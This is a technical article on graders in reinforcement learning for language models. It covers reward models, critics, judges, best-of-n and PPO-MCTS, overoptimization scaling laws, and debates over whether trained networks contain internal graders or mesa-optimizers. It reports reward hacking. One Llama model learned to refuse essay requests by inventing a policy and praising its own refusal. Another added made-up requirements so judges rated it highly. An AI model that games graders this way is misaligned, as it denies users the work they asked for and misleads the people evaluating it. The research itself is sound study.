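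The loss is $-\log P$ for the choice the person made, so the update is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives A a 0.69 chance of being preferred. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37, and the update raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.17, and the update raises B's score relative to A's in proportion to 0.69.

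A reward model's score has no natural zero, because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shift each model's scores so that the starting policy averages 0. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever the model's size.

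A language model can make the choices instead of people. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers. It judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the engineers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also kept the overall lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar, since a reward model can otherwise learn to favor longer answers. This left 66,000 pairs. The engineers trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

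In both cases, supervised learning creates the grader from a fixed set of labelled examples before reinforcement learning starts. The table compares this kind of grader with a critic and a coded check.

| Grader | What it comes from | When engineers make it | Does it change as the actor learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Compared or labelled answers | Before reinforcement learning | Usually not |
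| Critic | Returns from the actor's own answers | During reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Unit tests or answer check | Code that a person writes | Before reinforcement learning | No |

So in the usual method of training on human preferences, reinforcement learning creates only one of these graders, the critic, and methods such as GRPO don't create a critic.

### Rules, rubrics and judges

Coded checks are the simplest graders to describe. For math problems, DeepSeek had R1-Zero put its final answer in a specified place during training, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the later R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, based on the share of words in that language. This slightly lowered the model's performance but made its reasoning easier to read.

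Many tasks fall between an exact match and a matter of taste, and developers often combine graders for them. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers who fine-tune its models, describes graders that compare strings, measure how similar two texts are, run Python code, or ask a language model for a score. A "multigrader" combines several of these. In one example, the model has to extract a name and an email address. The name gets partial credit for a near match, the email gets 1 or 0, and the reward is the average, so an answer with the wrong email can't score above 0.5. The guide recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, because they show the training algorithm which changes helped. (OpenAI is now retiring this service.)

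No rule can grade an essay or a piece of advice, so engineers use a language model as a judge. They may give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Rubrics help judges that have no special training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with a much larger one, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A rubric raised agreement from 42 to 61 before the judge was trained for the task, but only from 88 to 90 afterwards.

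Some judges write their reasoning before scoring, and some can run code. One prompt in Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, asks for a poem of at least 350 words. A judge that only wrote text put the poem's length at 392 words and passed it, while a judge that ran a word count got 321 and failed it.

Xu and colleagues trained their judge with reinforcement learning. The judge earned a reward of 1 for picking the answer preferred by the reference label while following the format and tool rules, 0.1 for picking correctly but breaking one of those rules, and 0 otherwise. At 4 billion parameters, the version trained without copying a stronger judge did slightly better than the version that copied one. Reinforcement learning does produce a grader here, but only because the task was grading, so the actor being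 trained was the judge and its actions were scores.

### What remains in the deployed system

A language model trained this way can answer users without the reward model, the critic or the test cases. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't throw away your value model!* that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after PPO, and often don't save or release the critic.

A company's service can still have other graders around the model. DeepSeek's service has a risk control system that can replace an answer with a rejection. In the company's own safety test, this system cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights locally gets the actor without this filter, so "R1" has a grader at run time only if the name refers to the service rather than the weights.

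The filter can only block an answer. Other designs use a grader to decide which answer, or even which word, the user gets.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest such design is *best-of-n sampling*. The actor writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The actor's weights stay the same. If the reward model is replaced with a different one, the system may return a different answer to the next prompt, so the reward model is a used grader.

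The main drawback of best-of-$n$ sampling is that the system has to generate and score $n$ answers to return one. The gain depends on how good the grader is and how often the model produces a right answer. R1 solves 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with a single answer. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per problem, at least one was right on 90.0% of problems, which is what best-of-64 would achieve with a perfect verifier. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no grader, reached 86.7%, so a perfect verifier would have added only 3.3 percentage points.

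Selecting answers with a poor grader can be less accurate than majority voting. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, asked models trained with GRPO to judge their own solutions to AIME problems, though the models had not been trained to judge. Best-of-n selection using the resulting scores was much less accurate than majority voting.

### Reusing the critic during writing

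Unlike best-of-n, which scores only complete answers, a critic learns to score incomplete ones, so in principle it can guide the model during generation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested this with PPO-MCTS, which keeps both the policy and the critic from a PPO run and uses them in a tree search like AlphaZero's.

The system runs a search before it writes each token. The policy proposes the most probable next tokens, and the critic scores the text so far. In the main experiments, each search had 50 simulations.

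The search normally starts a new branch with $Q = 0$, but values from PPO can be in the tens, so an untried token at 0 looked far worse than one that had already scored 20, and the search stopped exploring. The researchers fixed this by starting each new branch at the critic's value for its parent.

In one task, the model had to continue a negative text in a positive tone, or the reverse. The table shows how often it succeeded, according to automatic evaluation.

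| Method | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 91.1% |

Using the critic to guide generation helped a great deal, although using it to choose among finished texts had almost no effect. In a second task, PPO-MCTS reduced the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations by about a third on average. Gains elsewhere were smaller. Accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 58.7% to 59.1%, and human raters preferred its chatbot answers by 5 points. Raters also found the tone-controlled texts somewhat less relevant to their prompts than ordinary PPO's, so the search reduced an aspect of quality that the critic didn't measure.

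Replacing the critic with the reward model made the results worse. For the chatbot, the average reward was 1.70 with the reward model guiding the search, 1.72 with no search and 1.75 with the critic. This is probably because reward models have usually been trained only on complete answers. Using the critic's scores token by token without a search did much worse, at 0.89. This resembles the Sokoban result, where an agent that used its value function at every move did worse than its policy head alone.

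These gains don't necessarily conflict with Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that a PPO critic could hardly tell good reasoning steps from bad ones, because the tasks are quite different. A few words often show whether a text is turning positive, while the value of a step in a proof may depend on work that comes much later.

PPO-MCTS is also slow. Liu, Cohen and colleagues estimate that with $S$ simulations per token, it takes roughly $2S$ times as long as ordinary generation, because both models run in each simulation. For $S = 50$, that is about 100 times as long, although the search can reuse part of the tree for the next token.

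### One model as reasoner and verifier

GRPO and similar methods have no critic to save. Sareen and colleagues noticed that they still generate something useful for making a grader: thousands of solutions, each already marked right or wrong. Their method, RL$^V$, uses these to train the same model as a verifier. It shows the model a problem and a solution, asks whether the solution is correct, and trains it to predict "Yes" or "No". The combined objective is

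$$J = J_{RL} + \lambda\, J_{verify}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the verification task counts. At run time, the model writes several solutions and then reads each one back. The probability it gives to "Yes" is the solution's score.

The system can return the highest-scoring solution, or it can add up the scores behind each final answer and return the answer with the highest total, which Sareen and colleagues call weighted voting. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.3 each, and two end in 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Majority voting returns 12, but weighted voting returns 15, because the scores for 15 total 1.5 and those for 12 total 0.9.

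With 512 samples per problem, the jointly trained model was 4 points more accurate on a standard mathematics test than a model trained only to solve problems and prompted to judge its own solutions. It reached the same accuracy with up to 32 times less computation at run time. Its lead was more than 10 points on physics questions, which weren't in its training. The verifier also worked on solutions from the model as it was before the training. Only 34% of those solutions were correct, and using the verifier raised accuracy by 5 points over majority voting.

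Using one model for both tasks takes little extra memory, but training it for both can make it worse at its main task, solving problems. With GRPO, raising $\lambda$ improved the model's accuracy as a verifier from about 50%, no better than guessing on a balanced set, to about 80%, but its accuracy in solving problems fell from about 54% to 35%. With a method similar to RLOO, verification improved about as much, and problem-solving was best at a middle value of $\lambda$. The experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so we don't know how severe the trade-off is in larger ones.

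The researchers also tried a PPO critic as the verifier. It could rank finished solutions, but less well than RL$^V$. It worked better when they averaged its values over the whole solution than when they used only the last value.

RL$^V$ puts the actor and the verifier into the same weights, but the model doesn't necessarily use the verifier whenever it writes. The surrounding program obtains the score after the solution is finished, and without that program the score plays no explicit part in the choice. Whether a model also checks its work unprompted, inside its reasoning, is a separate question.

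### Process reward models and tree search in DeepSeek-R1

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so engineers can use it to reward good steps during training or to guide a search at run time. DeepSeek tried both process reward models and tree search while developing R1 but kept neither. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses R1 as a case study, lists the company's reasons.

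Step scores were hard to assign, first because general reasoning doesn't divide into clear steps the way a chess game divides into moves. A line such as "let me try another approach" is neither right nor wrong by itself. Even when the steps were clear, it was hard to judge whether an intermediate one was correct. A learned grader could judge the steps, but DeepSeek reported that the actor would inevitably exploit it and that retraining it to keep up would complicate the whole process.

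The value model was a major obstacle to tree search. DeepSeek couldn't train one that was accurate enough at each point in a text, so search and training didn't improve each other as they do in AlphaZero. Kazemnejad and colleagues' measurements of critics suggest the same difficulty.

Search may still be useful for language models. DeepSeek's paper suggests that tree search could complement R1's long reasoning at run time, much as majority voting does. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search back into training with coded rewards. Its tree branches at reasoning steps instead of single tokens, and it chooses where to expand next from all the open ends of the tree instead of working down from the root each time. AlphaProof had an easier problem because Lean defines what counts as a step and checks each one.

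### How overoptimization grows

All these designs rely on a grader, and the system may select for the grader's errors. In 2022, when the standard actors were versions of GPT-3, Gao and colleagues measured how much this harms results with reward models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

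They tracked the distance between the new policy and the original one as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the same measure of difference between distributions as in the analysis of tree search. For best-of-n, the formula is $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly optimization starts to spoil it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n would give these results:

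| Answers sampled | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first 16 answers bring most of the gain. Beyond about 1,400, extra answers make the result worse, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they tested it at $n = 60{,}000$.

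Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger actor started from a higher score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance $d$ from the original policy. Reinforcement learning had to move much further from that policy than best-of-n to get the same gain, so $d$ can't be used to compare how strongly the two methods optimize. A penalty on this distance acted like stopping the run early and didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

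The fall after the peak is worse than the simple optimizer's curse predicts. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score on average, but by less, in line with the shrinkage factor in the Bayesian correction. The selected answer would disappoint the user but still be better, on average, than a random one. A falling gold score means the errors have some other pattern. For example, they may be much larger on the unusual answers that heavy optimization reaches.

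Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They treat answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL distance, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, the maximum gain is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times more data raises the maximum gain by less than 40%. The optimizer's curse grows just as slowly, because both involve picking the best of many normal draws. Allowing a distance much larger than $\log(pM)$ adds no benefit and risks overoptimization. In experiments with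 a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-log pattern explained 97–99% of the variation.

DeepSeek handled the problem mostly by limiting how long it trained on preference-based rewards. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because its engineers found that longer exposure could lead the model to exploit them. Leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the actor directly on preference pairs.

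### Answers that score highly with several judges

A gold model is a convenient substitute for the truth, but it makes errors of its own. Liu, Yu and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated Gao's set-up with language models as judges. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others, the *reasoning judges*, had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used each judge's scores as the reward for training small language models with GRPO.

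The judges that gave a score immediately led to the pattern Gao and colleagues had described. Most of the trained models ended up with the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither a rubric nor a KL penalty solved the problem.

When models were trained with reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores also kept rising, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read the answers of one of the trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, they found it was refusing to do the tasks. Asked for an essay about habits, it replied that the platform's policy didn't allow it to write essays. It then printed a line that appeared to end the response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. All 100 answers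 the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

The gold judge gave these answers high scores even though its instructions warned against such tricks, and several rewrites of the instructions didn't help. The answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a public test with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers instead of scoring one. The Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1, but only 39.1% on the test's hard prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It did so by adding made-up requirements that its own answer met, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as part of the user's request. The other two models trained with reasoning judges did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result depends partly on which model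 is trained.

The adversary trained against KataGo also beat other Go programs, but only occasionally. These language models' tricks transferred far more successfully to a new judge. The two experiments measure different things, but both suggest that an additional grader is a weak check if its errors resemble the first one's.

The researchers traced part of the effect to the gold judge's reasoning. They trained two more judges by reinforcement learning alone, without that reasoning, and the models trained with these judges exploited them but did not score well with the gold judge. Yet one of these judges agreed with the gold judge almost exactly as often as a judge trained on the reasoning (86.0 against 85.9 on the agreement scale), so a standard accuracy test would have rated them equal. Training on the gold judge's reasoning may have given judges its weaknesses as well as its standards,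 so that answers exploiting those judges also exploited the gold judge.

Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute, because they write out their reasoning about every answer the model produces. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each model and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs took about six times longer than marking them one at a time.

None of these judges is part of the trained Llama model, and if someone deleted them, the model would still refuse to write the essay until it was trained again. By contrast, an engineer can fix a best-of-n system with a faulty judge just by replacing the judge, because the actor's weights never changed.

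## Arguments on whether training produces an internal grader by default

The Llama model that learned to refuse essays runs without its judge, but it may have learned to predict the judge's scores and to use those predictions to choose its words. If so, it contains a grader that nobody had to build in. People disagree about how often training has this effect, partly because they mean different things by "containing a grader."

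### Every policy implies a grader

The implied grader is the easiest to establish, because there is a formula for it. When engineers train a language model on human preferences, they usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness, or entropy, which is why this is called *entropy-regularized* reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution:

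$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the highest value the objective can reach from this prompt. The right-hand side is therefore a reward minus a value, which is an advantage.

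The formula also works in reverse. For any policy and reference policy that both give every answer a nonzero probability, the left-hand side defines a reward function for which the policy is optimal. The table shows the scores this implies for an agent that picks action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2.

| Reference policy (A, B) | $\beta$ | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
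|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | −0.12 | 0.69 | −0.81 |

The gap in the first row is $\ln 4$, because A is four times as probable as B. In the last row, the action the agent usually avoids has the higher score. The agent is the same in every row, so the scores depend partly on what the observer chooses to compare the agent with. It is also impossible to tell from the scores how the agent arrives at 0.8. It might compare the outcomes of both actions, or it might roll a ten-sided die with A on eight faces.

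Rafailov and colleagues put the formula to practical use in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, and the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

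If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, so the preferred answer has a 0.53 chance of winning the comparison. The next update still pushes the two answers apart, with a weight of 0.47.

The DPO paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". *From r to Q* (2024) extends the idea to single tokens and concludes that a language model is always the optimal Q-function, in the entropy-regularized sense, for some reward function. The same is true of an untrained network, whose reward function would favour gibberish. To compute DPO's implied reward for an answer, a researcher compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to it, but the deployed system contains only the trained model.

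The disagreement is about whether a network estimates how good an option is before it sets how likely it is to pick it. The network's logits could also be read as scores, because with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$ they equal the implied advantages up to a constant, and changing a logit changes the choice. Every such network would then seem to have a used grader, even an untrained one, so this reading is as uninformative as the implied grader.

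No observation could count against the claim that an agent has an implied grader.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

An observer could try to work out which reward function the agent learned from. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explain why behaviour can't settle this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add this amount to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

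$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The optimal policy stays the same. In the maze, let $\Phi$ be 100 in the first cell of the left-hand corridor and 0 everywhere else. The first step to the left now earns −1 + 100 = 99, and the next earns −1 − 100 = −101. The left-hand walk still returns 5 in total, and the right-hand walk still returns 7. An agent that always turns right could have learned from either reward function, even though one of them gives 99 for the first step left.

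*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by the same positive number, can make a different policy optimal in some environment.

The value function itself can serve as the potential. Under the best policy, the junction is worth 7, the first cell to the right 8 and the first cell to the left 6. The new reward for turning right is −1 + 8 − 7 = 0, and for turning left it is −1 + 6 − 7 = −2, which are the advantages of the two moves. A derivation in *2D-DPO* (2024) leads to the same relation for the tokens of an optimal language model:

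$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The implied score of a token combines its own reward with the change in expected future reward, so a high score doesn't mean that training rewarded that token.

Different starting points can also lead to the same behaviour. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

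*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) discusses earlier work in which combining an agent's behaviour from several tasks left fewer candidate reward functions. But even if only one candidate remained, it would still be an implied grader, because an observer outside the agent would have computed it.

### Compact search and learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses when a trained network will itself run an optimization algorithm. In the paper's terms, such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the learning algorithm that produced it is the *base optimizer*. Training optimizes an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer searches through options and has to tell better ones from worse ones, so it would contain a grader and use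 it. Its objective could differ from the reward function, because the base optimizer selects weights only by the results they produce in training.

The main reason to expect mesa-optimizers is that search can be compact. A maze with 20 doors, each open or shut, has over a million possible layouts. A network could store the correct turns for every layout, or it could contain a short procedure that tries out routes and counts the moves, which would also work on layouts that weren't in training. If the network is small and the tasks are varied, training may favour the procedure.

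Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a related reason to expect a single goal. Training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more situations, so it might favour one goal that covers every context over many separate goals.

A weakness of this argument is that some procedures are even shorter than search and don't score anything. "Keep your right hand on the wall" gets a walker out of many mazes, although often by a longer route. A short procedure may also be hard for gradient descent to find. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where rules of thumb do badly. Evidence against it would be a network that handles new tasks of that kind well but has no internal score that changes its choices when altered.

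### Whether planning requires a grader

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, claimed in a comment on Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that human brains choose plans more or less by optimizing the output of a grader, and that it isn't feasible to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does otherwise.

Turner disagreed strongly. He replied that he usually considers at most three plans, and that his decisions depend mostly on which plans occur to him. He also denied that brains contain a function that would rule out every harmful plan if someone maximized it over all possible plans.

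But a brain could have a used grader without having that function, because it would only need to score the few plans that come to mind. In a follow-up essay, Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent generates five changes to its current plan, predicts where they lead, and keeps a change if its "diamond shard" scores the result higher than before. The shard is a used grader, even though the program is meant to illustrate an agent that isn't trying to get high grades. After the two had talked more, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

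Byrnes's claim supports the view that any agent that plans as well as a person contains a grader in the used sense. It is weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates the grader, because evolution may have supplied the evaluating parts of the brain, much as DeepMind's engineers supplied AlphaZero's value head. Humans are also only one example, which isn't enough to show that a grader is necessary. A single general agent that planned well without comparing scores would disprove that.

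### Heuristics that turn into a goal

Even if training instils only heuristics, an agent might later build a grader out of them. A commenter on Turner's follow-up illustrates this with a boy whose upbringing gave him many small habits of hard work. During a pandemic he moves to a tropical island, where his grandmother never disciplines him, his lessons are recorded videos, and little triggers the old habits. The commenter argues that the boy can still avoid drifting away from hard work by noticing that his habits all served it, adopting it as an explicit goal, predicting what will distract him, and planning around it.

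The commenter expects highly reflective AI systems to do this routinely, and worries about the result. A kind person whose habits include "don't kill" and "cheer people up" might merge them into a utilitarian theory, then follow the theory even when it conflicts with those habits. An AI system might misread its own heuristics in the same way.

The agent would use a grader of this sort, but would have made it by thinking, without any update to its weights. A researcher who examined the network on familiar tasks might not find the grader, because the agent would not need it there. The argument would look weaker if capable agents kept relying on habits in unfamiliar settings, even when they could describe those habits and had time to plan. It also depends on the agent wanting a single goal, whereas people who notice that their habits conflict often live with the conflict.

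### General agents and world models

The evidence so far consists of informal arguments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a related question, whether a capable agent must have learned how its environment works. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state, acts deterministically, and takes as input a goal, which is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The theorem also assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

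Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.07 when $n$ is 101 and 0.02 when $n$ is 1,001.

Each query gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a sticky door in the maze opens on 30% of pushes. An observer tells the agent to either turn left and then see the door open at most $k$ times in 20 pushes, or turn right and then see it open more than $k$ times. The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. An optimal agent turns right when $k$ is 5 or less and left when $k$ is 6 or more. Because the agent switches at $k = 6$, the observer estimates the door's probability of opening as 6/20, or 0.3.

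The observer infers this world model only from the agent's choices, so it is implied in the same way as an implied grader. It has more content than the scores in the earlier table because it must match the real environment. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem in decision theory, which describes agents as if they maximized expected utility. An observer may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, but this doesn't mean the agent has learned anything. They also caution that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or whether it plans with it.

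The theorem is about world models, not graders, and the goal comes from outside the agent, so the theorem can't show that the agent has a reward function or preferences of its own. But to choose the likelier of two outcomes, the agent must behave as if it had compared their chances of success, which are values.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state. The comparison is easiest to see in this proof, because the best strategy is to move at random after the first step, so the agent only needs to work out which option is likelier to succeed. If two options would succeed 80% and 20% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.2, the agent must pick the better one with a probability of at least 0.73.

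This still leaves open whether the agent makes the comparison at run time or has stored the answer. Cifuentes shows that the number of goals with only two alternatives grows as $2^{2n|S||A|}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In the environment Richens and colleagues used for their experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, that is more than $10^{60}$ goals even for $n = 1$. No network could store a separate answer for each, so an agent that handles all of them must work out many of the answers at run time. But the original proof uses only about $n$ of the goals, and a table could hold the answers to those. So the theorem is compatible with an agent that never evaluates anything, and the case for evaluation at run time depends on how many goals an agent can handle.

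The result has limits even for world models. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the extension may fail if slow success counts for less than fast success, and does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. However, the original method worked in experiments with agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

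### Reward as a training signal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against inferring an agent's goal from its training signal. Nothing in REINFORCE's update rule requires the trained network to represent reward. In the maze, the reward for reaching the exit strengthens whatever computation made the agent turn right, which could be a count of moves or a preference for turning right.

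The essay defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward, so the essay is mostly about what an agent aims at rather than what it contains.

Turner's argument implies that a reward function in the training code isn't evidence that the agent contains a copy of it. The network may still learn a different grader, such as one for distance to the exit, and it may learn to predict reward if doing so helps it act. If researchers regularly found that networks trained by policy gradients predict reward and use those predictions to choose actions, the argument would remain valid but matter much less. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO and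 REINFORCE.

### Values as many small influences

Turner's follow-up essay also proposes that training produces values instead of a grader. Each value is a collection of influences on decisions, called a *shard*, and each influence is active only in some contexts. Someone who values candy might have one influence that makes them reach for candy they can see, and another that makes getting candy a subgoal when they are hungry and could get some while carrying out their plan. Training strengthened each influence separately. Someone who lost a few of them would still value candy.

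Turner concludes that it makes no literal sense to maximize a value that is a collection of influences, because such a collection need not rank its own outputs, let alone score them numerically. If he is right, a network could pursue candy competently without containing a score for candy.

Byrnes replied that a grader could have the same properties. It might consist of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and score a plan by a weighted average of the grades of the patterns that fit it. Deleting a few patterns would hardly matter either. The influences Turner describes also make some plans more likely and others less likely, so adding them up gives a total for each plan.

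The two accounts predict different experimental results. If a network has one grader, raising the grader's estimate for an option should make the network more likely to choose that option in many situations. If it has many separate influences, an alteration that changes the choice in one situation should often do nothing in another. A network could also use a shared score for some decisions and habits for the rest.

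### Storing evaluations instead of repeating them

Evaluation at run time also takes extra computation, which is why PPO-MCTS is slow. A network that chooses an action in one pass has a fixed number of layers, so any search inside it must be short and leaves fewer layers for other work. This is evidence against long internal searches, but much weaker evidence against a quick estimate of how well things are going, since a single pass can produce one.

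A trained policy may not need to search if it has stored the results of earlier evaluations, as the policy heads of AlphaGo Zero and MuZero largely did. Once the stored answer is good enough, evaluating the options again doesn't improve the result, so training is unlikely to strengthen the ability to evaluate them. Redwood Research suggests that reasoning that is never used during training might even atrophy.

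Stored evaluations work less well when the situation changes. Suppose someone blocks the right-hand corridor of the maze while the agent watches. An agent that evaluates its options turns left at once, while an agent with a stored answer keeps turning right until further training corrects it. If a network adapts immediately to many such changes, of kinds it never met in training, that is evidence that it does more than store past evaluations. Search greatly improves play in Go, which suggests that storage has limits even without such changes.

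If the efficiency argument is right, networks will store answers for familiar situations and evaluate options only where that is worthwhile. They could still represent a grader, because a network may keep an estimate that it no longer needs for making its choice.

### Agents that predict reward

The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* asks how widely Turner's claim applies. It reports that the writer gwern disputes the claim and holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Model-based agents are the clearest case. MuZero, for example, compares moves partly by predicted reward because its engineers designed it to. Turner's 2023 note allows for such agents.

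Part of the dispute is over what "the agent's target" means. One commenter on Turner's essay points out that it can refer to the target of the learning algorithm or of the trained policy. PPO's target is reward by definition, but the policy it produces may have a different one. Another participant notes that model-free training can produce an agent that optimizes reward, and model-based training can produce one that doesn't. The type of algorithm is therefore evidence, but not proof, of what a network has learned.

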